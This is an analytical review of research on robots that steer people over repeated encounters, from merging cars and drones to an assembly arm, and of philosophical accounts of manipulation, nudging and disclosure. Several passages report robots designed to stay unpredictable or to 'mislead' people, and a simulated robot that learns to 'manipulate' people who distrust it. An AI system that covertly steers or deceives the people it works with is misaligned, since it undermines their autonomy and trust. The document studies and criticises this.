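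Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the online participants learned to ignore the car, while the people at the wheel learned to anticipate and avoid it. But the study had no comparison in which people drove beside a car that wasn't meant to slow them down, so some of the change may have come from getting used to any nearby car. The result still fits Durdu and colleagues' report that once people understood the moving furniture, they rarely changed their intentions because of it.

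### Planning for a person who learns

Sagheb and colleagues blame the fading on the human model. A planner that assumes drivers always slow down when the car merges will keep merging after they have learned to speed up instead. The proposed remedy is to model two things that change at different speeds. A person's strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively, can change from one encounter to the next. The rule by which the person chooses a strategy changes more slowly, as they form a view of what the robot tends to do:

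next strategy = a function of the situation, both parties' actions, the current strategy and the current rule

next rule = a function of the situation, both parties' actions and the current rule

Many earlier planners track the strategy but treat the rule as fixed. The new planner cannot observe either one, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them as the person acts. It then looks for the actions that earn the most reward over all the encounters, taking into account how those actions will affect the person's later responses. Exact solutions are often too slow to compute, so the software approximates them.

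Modelling how people adapt can make a robot influence them less often. Suppose the arm at the bench can push for part A by heading towards it. It gains a point if the operator switches from B to A, and loses a point if they refuse. The operator switches with probability 0.6 if the arm left them alone on the previous product. If it pushed last time, they remember that it gives way, and the probability drops to 0.3. An arm with a fixed model of the operator calculates that every push will gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so it pushes every time. But each push after the first has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the arm's expected total over four products is 0.2 − (3 × 0.4) = −1. An arm that modelled the operator's memory could push on every second product and expect to score 0.4.

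Sagheb and colleagues tested their planner over 100 encounters with simulated drivers. The drivers became aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and became defensive again after a crash. The new planner slowed them down more than a planner with a fixed human model did, and caused fewer collisions. But its human model already included the aggressive and defensive roles that the simulated drivers switched between, and real drivers are unlikely to match a planner's model so closely.

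### Why some controllers act unpredictably

People who work out that a robot always gives way can go first every time. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) paid online participants to cross a one-lane bridge 20 times while a virtual self-driving car came the other way. Each crossing paid 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds it took. For 18 of the participants, the car backed off whenever they took the bridge, even if it had the right of way. Sixteen of them took advantage of this, all more than once.

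One response is to make the robot harder to predict. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* proposed adding random noise to the robot's actions, rewarding it for getting into unfamiliar situations, or rewarding it for keeping the person unsure of what it wants. The last of these uses the following score:

score = task reward + λ × the person's uncertainty about the robot's reward function

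The designer chooses the weight λ. In simulations, this method slowed all five kinds of artificial driver more than random noise did. The paper acknowledges that the method reverses the usual aim of designing robots to reveal their intentions, and that such a robot may "mislead" people.

Eleven people tried this method with a drone. They walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone crossed their path 25 times with each of two controllers. One controller always gave way at the same distance from the person, while the other varied the distance. The drone spent significantly less time backing up with the unpredictable controller, which the researchers took as a sign that people were yielding to the drone.

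The time a drone spends backing up also depends on how close it lets people come before it retreats. A drone that lets them come closer could back up for less time even if they walked exactly as before. The study also provides little evidence about whether the drone's influence fades. The predictable drone backed up for longer in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

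Sagheb and colleagues tested the full two-timescale planner in a driving simulator. Twenty people each had 60 encounters with each of three autonomous cars, half on a highway and half at an intersection. The first car used a fixed human model, the second used the same model but added random noise to its actions, and the third used the two-timescale planner. Drivers made significantly less progress against the third car in both settings. It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Drivers rated it less predictable than the other two and said they changed their inputs more because of it.

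According to Sagheb and colleagues, all three cars influenced people at first, but only the third still influenced them by the end. The evidence on how long the influence lasted comes from graphs and example trajectories, because the significance tests compare averages over all the encounters. Random noise did not preserve the second car's influence, possibly because a slight wobble does not hide which lane a car is heading for.

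### What unpredictability does to trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured what this costs in trust. In their driving simulator, an autonomous car repeatedly tried to merge into the participant's lane. Its software tracked a fast-changing strategy, which weighed the driver's progress against safety, and a slow-changing belief about whether the car was assertive or would give way. It chose movements partly by their effect on that belief:

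belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost is lowest when the driver is unsure whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is lowest when the driver is sure. A smaller term in each cost lowers the influence cost when the driver expects the car to push in, and the trust cost when the driver expects it to yield. Setting β to 1 produces a pure influence controller, and setting it to 0 produces a transparent one.

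A third controller switched between the two settings from one merge to the next. It used pure influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or if the driver seemed fairly sure that the controller would yield. Otherwise it was transparent. All three controllers rejected plans that the software judged too risky.

Thirty people drove 20 merges against each controller and rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives the median ratings.

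| Controller | Trusted it to behave safely | Felt comfortable | Felt tense or uneasy | Could anticipate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Pure influence | 2 | 2 | 5 | Not reported |

Drivers made the most progress against the transparent car, and their progress increased as they learned that it would let them through. The switching car held them back significantly more than the transparent car did, and about as much as the pure influence car (p = 0.81 for the difference). Drivers trusted the switching car significantly more than the pure influence car.

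Mun and colleagues conclude that switching keeps the influence while limiting the loss of trust, but the loss is still considerable. The median trust rating for the switching car was 3, so at least half the participants rated their trust below the middle of the scale. Participants also felt as uneasy with it as with the pure influence car.

The experiment cannot show how much of the trust came from transparency, because the transparent car also gave way. People may prefer a car that lets them go first. Mun and colleagues also simulated a transparent but assertive car. The simulated drivers made about as much progress against it as against the transparent car that gave way (1,963 versus 1,958 units), and much more than against the pure influence car (1,534). The researchers infer that influence depends on predictability, not on whether drivers expect the car to yield.

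The researchers largely built that result into the simulation by programming the simulated driver to turn aggressive whenever it stayed fairly sure what the car would do, and cautious whenever it was very unsure. This driver exploits any predictable car, including one it expects will push in.

Real drivers probably distinguish between cars that yield and cars that do not. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people in a driving simulator responded significantly differently to cars that yielded, cars that did not and cars that reacted to them. In Pandya and colleagues' diamond game, people said they changed their choices most often because of a robot that was easy to predict and never gave way. People therefore seem likely to learn to exploit robots that predictably give way, but it seems less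 likely that predictability alone would end a robot's influence.

### Influence from a predictable robot

Cooper and colleagues' bridge experiment included a car that people could learn to predict but not exploit. If a driver forced this car off the bridge, it honked. In the next round, it honked throughout and blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds, which limited the driver's pay for that round to about two cents. If the driver then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

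Of the 31 people who forced the retaliating car to back off, 14 never did it again. All 16 people who forced the car that always gave way to back off did so more than once. The retaliating car's behaviour seemed fair to 85% of its group, compared with 91% for the car that always gave way, but the difference was not significant. The horn and the delay always came together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, though the researchers had noticed that people did not understand the car's reaction without the horn. This approach would suit an assembly bench badly, because a robot arm that punished the operator by working slowly would also delay the product.

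Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, argue that deliberate unpredictability can be criticized as "strategic dishonesty". They propose that a car should publicly commit to a rule for when it will signal. In their example, a driver and an autonomous car reach an intersection at the same time. The driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and will be cautious only if that estimate rises to at least 40%. The car's announced rule is to signal by edging forward every time it plans to go and about 22% of the times it plans to stop.

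For a driver who fully trusts the announcement, seeing the car edge forward raises the chance that it will go to 53%. Peng and colleagues assume a less trusting driver, who gives this new estimate a weight of 0.6 and the old one a weight of 0.4:

belief that the car will go = (0.4 × 20%) + (0.6 × 53%) ≈ 40%

This is just enough to make the driver cautious. The car edges forward in about 38% of encounters, so the driver is cautious in that many. If the car edged forward only when it meant to go, the figure would be 20%. Below a trust weight of 0.25, no signal would work. Overestimating trust can also be dangerous. In a simulation where the car assumed full trust, it edged forward too little to persuade the driver, both vehicles went, and about 20% of encounters ended in a collision.

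The driver in this example knows the rule and can still be influenced by it, even though nearly half of the forward movements come from cars that are about to stop. Peng and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated drivers whose trust never changed, so it is unknown whether real drivers would stay cautious after seeing many cars edge forward and then stop. They suggest that an assembly robot could similarly use a slight arm movement to prepare a co-worker for a handover.

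### When robot and operator share a goal

A handover differs from these driving tasks because both parties want it to succeed. In Sagheb and colleagues' studies, drivers earned points for progress that the car was trying to prevent, and in Mun and colleagues' study, the driver and the car competed for space in a lane. The drivers had a reason to resist the car's influence, and anything they learned about the car helped them do so.

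Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, show how the incentive to be readable depends on the relationship. In their simulations, one software agent knows the goal and another has to infer it by watching. The first agent is trained to maximise:

score = its own reward + β × the information its behaviour gives about the goal

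Here β is a different weight from the one in BAIT. The first agent learns to reveal the goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative. In two simple games, the watching agent earned more reward when the first agent had learned to reveal the goal, and less when the first agent had learned to hide it.

The conflict between lasting influence and transparency should therefore be weaker where the robot and the operator share a goal. Suppose the arm has a newer drawing showing that A must go first, and it moves clearly towards A. The operator has no reason to resist, and will learn from experience that following the arm saves rework. Parekh and colleagues' block-stacking robot was still influencing people at the end of 35 rounds, which offers modest support, though those people had no particular tower in mind.

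Sharing people's main goal may not be enough. In the pendulum task by Losey and Sadigh, the robot also aimed to make people do more of the work, which led them to doubt that it shared their goal at all.

Similarly, an arm and an operator may share the goal of finishing the product but plan to do the steps in different orders. If the operator learns that the arm will give way, the arm's influence will probably fade, as the car's did. The driving and drone studies didn't test this, because none gave the person and the robot a joint task.

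Unpredictability would be a poor choice for a factory even if it prolonged an arm's influence. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of software models of workers and their surroundings, warns that unpredictable changes in a robot's behaviour may increase mental workload and reduce trust. It recommends keeping such changes limited, visible to the worker and, where possible, gradual. The drone stayed influential partly by varying how close people could get before it retreated, but an operator beside a moving arm needs to know that distance.

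### How far adaptation protects people

The drivers learned to resist the autonomous car without anyone warning them, so adaptation naturally limits influence. But it takes time, and each new operator has to start from the beginning. It works best when people can see what they are losing because of the influence. The drivers had a score on the screen, whereas the people who came to like a Monet painting more after operating an android had no comparable sign that their preference had changed.

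People also differ in how much they adapt. *Becoming Team Members* describes an experiment in which people and a robot learned to work together over eight runs of a rock-clearing task. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by how they adapted, and one group did not adapt at all.

Others adapt by relying on the robot more. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot for three weeks. The participants learned to interpret its movements, such as the small corrections it made while looking for a way round an obstacle. One participant wanted to act independently at first, but by the second week used the robot's buttons to delegate to it in noisy, crowded places. The change may have been sensible, but it shows that familiarity can make people more willing to follow a robot's lead.

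Distrust does not always protect people either. In simulations for *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot planned using a model in which people who distrusted it did the opposite of what it recommended. The best policy it could find was to "manipulate" them when their trust was low. Adding a reward for gaining trust could prevent this. The two-timescale planner poses a similar problem because it predicts how people learn, and people's adaptation protects them less the better a robot can predict it.

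Adaptation can also remove useful influence. Peng and colleagues warn that drivers who have learned to ignore an autonomous car may become more reckless. An operator who has learned that it is safe to ignore the arm's movements towards A may still ignore them when a new drawing requires A to go first.

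## The difference between help and manipulation

Most people would say that a robot arm helps an operator when it brings the part they need, and manipulates them when it lies about which part is faster. Many of the robots described so far are harder to classify. An arm that commits to order A gives the operator no false information but leaves them worse off. An arm that presents a screwdriver handle-first helps the operator, who may not notice that the arm has changed their grip.

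Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what lies in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. In everyday speech, people tend to confuse the two questions because calling someone manipulative is already a criticism.

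### What makes influence manipulative

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their fuller definition adds that the manipulator acts intentionally and exploits weaknesses in the person's decision-making. They consider the threat to people's autonomy, or ability to make their own choices, a deeper harm than any loss of money.

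The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is hard to turn into a definition. A definition that requires deliberation to play no part at all would cover hardly anything except hypnosis or subliminal advertising, and would exclude guilt trips. Including every non-rational influence would make dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation.

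Two more specific accounts define manipulation as trickery or as pressure. A trickster gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a version of this account as the most influential, but rejects it. Philosophers disagree about whether the state of mind has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The factual version is easier to apply to an assembly robot, because the robot has no opinion about whether a state of mind is faulty. Pressure means making it unpleasant to refuse, without going as far as coercion, as when someone nags or sulks. Because some clear cases of manipulation involve only trickery and others only pressure, several philosophers accept either as sufficient, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

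Klenk (2021) proposes in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence. The influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. Even if designers are certain that starting with A is better for the operator, they are careless in this sense if they program the arm with whichever movement gets the most people to take A. Klenk treats manipulation as morally neutral and suspects that it is often permissible, for example when parents deal with young children.

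Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a definition. They describe four axes on which definitions can differ:

- *Incentive*: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
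- *Harm*: the person would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action.

They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they find problems with measuring all four. Harm, for example, has to be measured against a baseline. If the baseline is the person's original state, a news service would count as harming its readers by informing them, because it changes what they believe.

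*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a more recent account written about robots that adapt to individual users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives. It contrasts these objectives with the user's "reflective interests", presumably what the user would want after thinking it over. Manipulation can be unintentional, as when people grow attached to a robot and become more compliant. Andriella and colleagues add that manipulation is not always unethical, because influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. By their definition, though, influence that mainly serves the user's interests isn't manipulation.

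### Verdicts on the bench cases

Details affect how these accounts classify the five cases at the bench and the leader-follower game. Suppose the arm gets a higher reward if the operator does what it is steering them towards, and its planner chose each action because of the response it predicted. The operator can see the arm move but doesn't know that it plans this way. The handle-first grip and the truthful message benefit the operator, while the other actions leave them slightly worse off.

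| What the robot does | Hidden influence | Trickery or pressure | Careless influence | Whose interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks B | No. It removes an option and doesn't exploit a weakness in decision-making | Pressure if B is still within reach, otherwise closer to coercion | Yes. It works even if the operator sees no reason to prefer A | Doubtful. It serves the robot but works on the operator's reach, not their thinking |
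| Presents the handle first | Doubtful. It may go unnoticed, but it makes up for a weakness | Neither. Nothing is false and refusing costs nothing | Yes, unless the designers chose it to show where to hold the tool | Not manipulation. It serves the operator |
| Starts towards A | Yes, if the operator thinks the arm is only responding to them | Trickery if it gives a false impression, such as that B is unavailable | Yes, if the planner would use any movement that worked | Manipulation. It uses the operator's reaction for the robot's benefit |
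| Truthfully says A is faster | No, unless the message conceals its purpose | Neither, unless an omission makes it misleading | Depends on why the designers chose the message | Not manipulation. It serves the operator |
| Falsely says A is faster | Yes. The operator doesn't know what is really changing their mind | Trickery | Yes. It offers a reason that does not exist | Manipulation. It exploits the operator's trust |
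| Commits to order A | No. The operator understands the situation | Pressure. Keeping to B would score 0 | Unclear | Doubtful. The robot gains at the operator's expense, but the operator reasons correctly |

Incentive and intent are present in every row by assumption, so the cases differ only on Carroll and colleagues' other two axes.

| What the robot does | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks B | Low, unless it looks accidental | Slight |
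| Presents the handle first | Moderate. Few people would think about it | None |
| Starts towards A | High | Slight |
| Truthfully says A is faster | Low | None |
| Falsely says A is faster | High | Slight, plus a false belief |
| Commits to order A | Low | The operator scores 6 instead of 8 |

Defining manipulation as careless influence gives the most surprising results. Under this definition, a truthful message is manipulative if the designers tested twenty messages and kept the one that made the most people take A, but not if they chose it because it informs the operator. This may seem harsh, but it draws attention to how designers select a robot's behaviour, which people can't learn from the message alone.

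To apply the account, Klenk suggests asking whether designers would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons. If they would have, the influence is manipulative. (In Klenk's example, about notifications from a meditation app, the answer "no" indicates manipulation, which appears to be a slip.) By this test, the commitment to order A is not manipulative, because it works only if the operator sees that A now scores better. But the arm created that reason. A threat also works by creating a reason, and Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, so it is unclear whether the commitment is manipulative.

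### Open pressure and hidden benefits

The accounts disagree most about open pressure. Suppose the arm holds out A and beeps every three seconds until the operator takes it. The operator knows what the beeping is for, so the influence isn't hidden, yet people often call nagging manipulative. Klenk discusses a more serious case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a worker openly tempts a rival for a promotion, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the worker will get the job.

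Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Neither description fits an operator who takes A after the tenth beep just to stop the noise, because the operator hasn't come to think that A is better and could have refused. The pressure account fits this case better.

Klenk has another objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose two operators work with identical robot arms, and only one notices that the arm is steering people towards A. If manipulation has to stay hidden to succeed, only the operator who didn't notice has been manipulated, although both arms did the same thing. Klenk also worries that this view encourages policymakers to train people to spot manipulation instead of dealing with those responsible for it. Defenders of the view could count attempts at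 hidden influence as manipulation, although Susser and colleagues do not. Counting attempts seems sensible for judging a robot's design, because designers control what the robot is designed to do but can't control who notices.

The accounts also disagree about hidden influence that benefits the operator. Suppose that starting with B strains the wrist, so the designers make the arm hold A slightly nearer. The operator tends to take the nearest part, so she starts with A and never finds out why. This influence is careless in Klenk's sense, but it is not manipulation under Andriella and colleagues' definition, because it serves the operator. It isn't obviously trickery either, since A is the better choice. Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would probably count it as manipulation, because he thinks manipulation can consist of getting people to do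 what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

Everyone in this dispute could agree about what the robot arm did and what happened to the operator's wrist, but they would still disagree about whether it is bad to be left out of a decision that turned out well.

### The argument against hidden help

The argument that it is wrong to steer an operator without their knowledge, even for their own good, has three premises.

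*The choice of which part to take first belongs to the operator.* An employer could object that the company should decide the order of work, but then a supervisor could tell the operator to start with A. If the company has left the choice to the operator, its authority to give instructions doesn't entitle it to get the same result in secret.

*Hidden steering takes away part of that choice.* Critics can point out that nobody knows everything that affects their decisions. For example, the position of the trays influences which part people pick up, but nobody feels that this takes away their choice. It is also unclear how much a person has to know for influence not to be covert. Carroll and colleagues ask whether influence is covert if someone doesn't know how a system was trained, how it decides, or that it is running at all, and they doubt that one answer fits every context.

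A reasonable reply is that operators need to know whatever would change their response. They don't need to know how the planner searches through possible movements, but they do need to know that the arm holds A nearer so that they will take it, because some would reach past A if they knew. Without knowing this, they can't consent to the influence or resist it. The trays are different because they don't adjust to what the operator was about to do.

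Cash machines are a good counterexample to the claim that taking away part of a choice wrongs the operator even if they benefit. Borenstein and Arkin mention in *Robotic Nudges* that the machines now return the card before dispensing the money so that customers don't forget their card. Customers may not notice the influence, and few would mind it. Some philosophers defend such measures as weak paternalism, which protects people from harm they would have avoided if they had known more or been thinking clearly.

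But nearly every customer wants to keep their card, and anyone who wondered about the design could guess its purpose. An assembly robot's designers have to guess what a particular operator would approve of, and if they guess wrong, the operator won't know there is anything to correct. The robot could explain to the operator in one sentence that B strains the wrist.

This reply works only where there is time to explain. Nobody would blame a robot arm for quietly blocking a hand about to touch a hot surface. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that hidden steering wrongs the operator but a large enough benefit can justify it if that benefit can't be achieved openly. Saving a second per product is unlikely to be a large enough benefit. Preventing a wrist injury is large enough, but the designers could do that openly.

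### The argument that only results matter

The opposing argument starts from the fact that people and robots who work together can't avoid affecting each other.

*Whatever the robot does will influence the operator.* This premise seems true, at least when the operator is undecided. Even a robot without a human model seems to influence people. In Pandya and colleagues' diamond game, people reported that the robot without one changed their choices the most. A parked arm can also affect the operator's choice by making one tray easier to reach than the other.

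Choosing to influence someone in a particular way can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges argue along the lines that it isn't wrong in itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with an example. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man on his way to a job interview who deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

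Deliberate influence needs its own justification, and the fact that accidental influence is everywhere doesn't provide one. A defender could reply that the man acted wrongly only because he harmed his rival, since few people would complain if he had bumped a stranger away from a closing door. But they might well complain if he'd had plenty of time to say "mind the door".

Even if the method is not wrong in itself, good results do not seem to be enough to make influence acceptable. Suppose A is better for the operator's wrist but no faster, and the arm claims that it is faster. The operator takes A and avoids the strain, as they would have after a truthful warning, yet most people would still object to the lie. Someone who cares only about results can answer that operators who discover the lie will stop trusting the arm. That is a real harm, but the lie seems objectionable even if nobody ever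 discovers it.

Judging by results also requires someone to decide which results count. In the leader-follower game, order A has the higher combined score but gives the operator two fewer points. An employer who counts finished products may call this an improvement, but the operator may disagree. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that deciding which changes in people are harmful involves contested value judgements.

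The argument shows that not all intentional influence is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. People can also ask to be influenced. Even the arm's parking position favours one part or the other, and designers are still responsible if they choose it without thinking about the effect, so the results of influence matter as well as the method.

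### Whether a machine can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and it is doubtful whether an assembly robot has intentions like a person's. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by defining intent in terms of planning, as described above. They stress that they make no claim about machine minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems.

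They separate this kind of intent from incentive. A robot has an incentive to influence a choice if there is a causal path from its actions, through the choice, to its reward. Such an incentive can arise by accident, as when a robot arm is rewarded for correct predictions and so has an incentive to influence the choices it predicts. But the arm may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it has had too little training.

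Carroll and colleagues discuss several proposed tests for intent. Under Henry Ashton's conditions, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. These conditions may be too easy to meet. The arm that blocked B on its shortest route to the parking position would meet them if its software predicted that the operator would then take A and the arm benefited from this, even though it chose the route to save time.

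Work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggests a stricter test, which is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The arm that planned for order A switches to order B if the operator's intention is fixed in its human model, so its plan depends on influencing the operator. An arm that always fetches the part the operator most probably wants would act the same under either human model.

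The test is harder to run on RILI, the block-stacking robot, because the numbers in its human model have no obvious meaning. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system's internal concepts may differ from ours, so researchers examining its internals might not recognise planning to influence someone. Researchers could still pair the robot with partners who ignore it and see whether its behaviour changes.

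The alternative is to look for intent in the people who designed the robot, as Klenk's test does by asking why they chose a method. Klenk also raises the possibility that machines cannot aim to reveal reasons, since most don't understand what a reason is. In that case, almost any deliberate influence by a machine would be careless. This looks less certain for robots with language models, such as the one that argued for particular charities and answered objections, but it remains plausible for a robot arm whose planner represents only positions, probabilities and scores.

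Looking only at people's intentions can miss cases that matter. Suppose a manager increases the arm's reward for speed, and the planner responds by blocking B. Neither the manager nor the designer thought of blocking. Andriella and colleagues allow for this kind of manipulation, which they trace to how the robot models and interacts with users. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they are pursuing an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Her description would fit a company that gave a robot a human model and a reward for speed and never checked how the robot affected operators.

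A more radical option is to drop intent from the definition altogether, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) do in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a study of how online product listings influence AI shopping agents. They count a change to a listing as a nudge if it has the right effect, whether it came from design, imitation or accident. A similar definition for robots would make measurement easier, but it would not distinguish an arm that blocks B by chance from one that planned to block B.

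The planning test is probably the most useful one for an engineer who wants to find and fix the behaviour, but it doesn't show who is to blame. Blame depends on what the designers and the employer knew, wanted, and should have checked.

### The debate over robotic nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or changing incentives. Frey and Ethayarajh add that it must be easy to avoid. Nudges can still be powerful. In research that Frey and Ethayarajh cite, automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%.

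At the bench, presenting the handle first and sending the truthful message are both nudges. Blocking B is not a nudge because it removes an option, and committing to order A is not one because it changes what the operator gains from B. Starting towards A is a borderline case, since A will now arrive sooner. Even the false message fits the definition, because B remains available and takes no more time or effort than before, so calling something a nudge doesn't show that it is acceptable.

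Borenstein, an ethicist, and Arkin, a roboticist, opened a debate about whether robots should nudge people. They wrote about companion robots, which they thought could influence people more than a phone can, because a robot shares a room with its user and can gesture, move closer or touch them. They also thought robot nudges differ from human ones because a designer can control a robot's behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's, and because users may be able to choose which nudges a robot is allowed to make.

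They were most interested in nudges that benefit someone else. In one example, a robot taps a working parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. Paternalism can't justify this, because the person being nudged isn't the one who benefits. An assembly arm that slowed down to stop its operator from overloading a colleague further along the line would raise the same problem.

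Borenstein and Arkin describe two main objections to nudging. It may fail to respect people as rational agents, and others may misuse it, as marketers and politicians have misused similar techniques. They do not reach a verdict, but they compare three designs:

- *Opt in*: the robot nudges only in ways the user has chosen.
- *Opt out*: the robot nudges by default until the user changes the setting.
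- *No way out*: the user can't turn the nudges off, except by not buying or using the robot.

Letting users opt in respects their autonomy best. An opt-out system takes advantage of people's tendency to keep default settings, which could benefit more people but may leave users feeling that the technology controls them. The argument for not letting users opt out at all is that the good of society can sometimes outweigh a user's freedom.

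These options assume that the user and the owner are the same person. In a factory, the employer buys the arm and probably chooses its settings, so the operator may be unable to opt out of a nudge that the employer has opted into. The choice protects the operator's autonomy only if the operator can change the setting without being penalised.

Later contributions differ on how much autonomy should count. *Who Is Afraid of Robotic Nudges?* argues that liberalism gives no single answer, because the answer depends on how people understand and value autonomy. If autonomy means having options, a robot arm that leaves B within reach respects it. If autonomy means acting on reasons the operator has considered, the operator also needs to know why A is nearer.

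*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) is more favourable and proposes that robots nudge people towards contemplative practices, which could help them develop dispositions such as concern for others. This partly answers the worry that nudges don't respect people as rational agents, because these nudges lead to more reflection. An assembly arm could do something similar, without favouring either part, by pausing before a step that can't be undone to give the operator time to think. Someone would still have to decide when operators need to reflect, and pausing too often would pressure them.

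### Questions for a given case

No single account handles every case well, but together they suggest five questions about a robot's action.

1. *Did the robot act on its estimate of the person's intention?* If it only made the estimate, it was predicting.
2. *Would it have done the same if its software had expected the person's choice to stay the same?* If so, it was assisting, even if it happened to change the choice. If not, influence was part of the plan.
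3. *Could the person still choose the other option just as easily?* If not, the robot was applying pressure, or coercing the person if no acceptable option remained.
4. *Would the influence still work if the person knew what the robot was doing and why?* If it would, and the other option was just as easy, the robot was nudging openly. Influence that depends on ignorance or a false belief is manipulation under the hidden-influence account, and often under the trickery account too.
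5. *Whose goals did the influence serve, and would the person endorse it on reflection?* If it mainly served the employer or the robot's reward, the case for calling it manipulation is stronger. If it served the person, the accounts disagree, and anyone defending it should explain why the robot couldn't have acted openly.

Andriella and colleagues treat the erosion of autonomy as a separate risk from manipulation. People may gradually leave decisions to a robot that anticipates their needs, and lose skill or confidence as a result. They consider assistance justified when it improves a person's ability to act, and a problem when it replaces the person's judgement.

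Suppose the arm's software estimates a two-thirds chance that the operator wants A. If the arm stays parked, the software is only predicting. If the arm fetches A because the operator probably wants it, it is assisting. If it fetches A because the company wants more products started with A, it could be nudging or manipulating. It is nudging if a notice on the bench explains this and the operator can get B just as quickly. It is manipulating if the operator believes it is only responding to their movements, and would stop following it if they knew the truth. The arm's movement looks the same whether it is assisting, nudging or manipulating.

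## Making the robot's influence visible

An operator who can't tell from the arm's movement why it is fetching A needs another source of information. Designers could have the robot disclose its *prediction* of what the operator will do, its *next action*, or its *aim*, meaning the choice it is trying to get the operator to make. The robot can disclose any of these without the others.

Suppose the company rewards the arm for products started with A. The software estimates an 80% chance that the operator intends to take B, but its human model predicts that most operators will take A if the arm holds it out. A screen above the bench reads "Predicted next part: B (80%)" and "Robot fetching: A". Both lines are true, but neither shows that the arm is fetching A to change the operator's mind. The operator will probably assume that the arm is trying to help by keeping both parts within reach.

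| What the screen discloses | What the operator can do with it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: "Next part: B (80%)" | Correct a wrong guess | What the arm will do about it |
| Next action: "Fetching A" | Keep clear of the arm or plan around it | Why the arm is fetching A |
| Aim: "This robot scores more when you start with A" | Discount the arm's offer, or object to it | Whether A is any worse for the operator |

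The aim is the hardest to disclose because it may not be written down anywhere, and publishing the robot's reward function would not make it obvious. The software could instead check whether the arm would still fetch A if the robot's model of the operator kept their choice fixed. If it would not, the screen could add that the robot's plan relies on the operator switching to A.

### Movement that shows a goal

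A robot can show its next action without a screen, through the way it moves. Planning software normally picks a short, efficient path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such a path predictable, because an observer who already knows the goal would expect it. An operator who doesn't know the goal has to work it out from the movement. If trays A and B are side by side, a straight reach for A looks much like a reach for B until the arm has nearly arrived. *Legible motion* is movement shaped so that an observer can quickly tell the robot's goal. Here, the arm would swing out early to the side of A away from B, which takes longer but soon makes clear that the goal isn't B.

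A common measure of legibility averages the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the movement:

legibility = sum of (weight × probability of the true goal) / sum of the weights

Suppose the four quarters of a reach for A have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the operator's estimated probability that the arm is going to A might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and then 0.9, which gives a legibility of 0.56. On the curved path, it might be 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 and then 1, which gives about 0.83.

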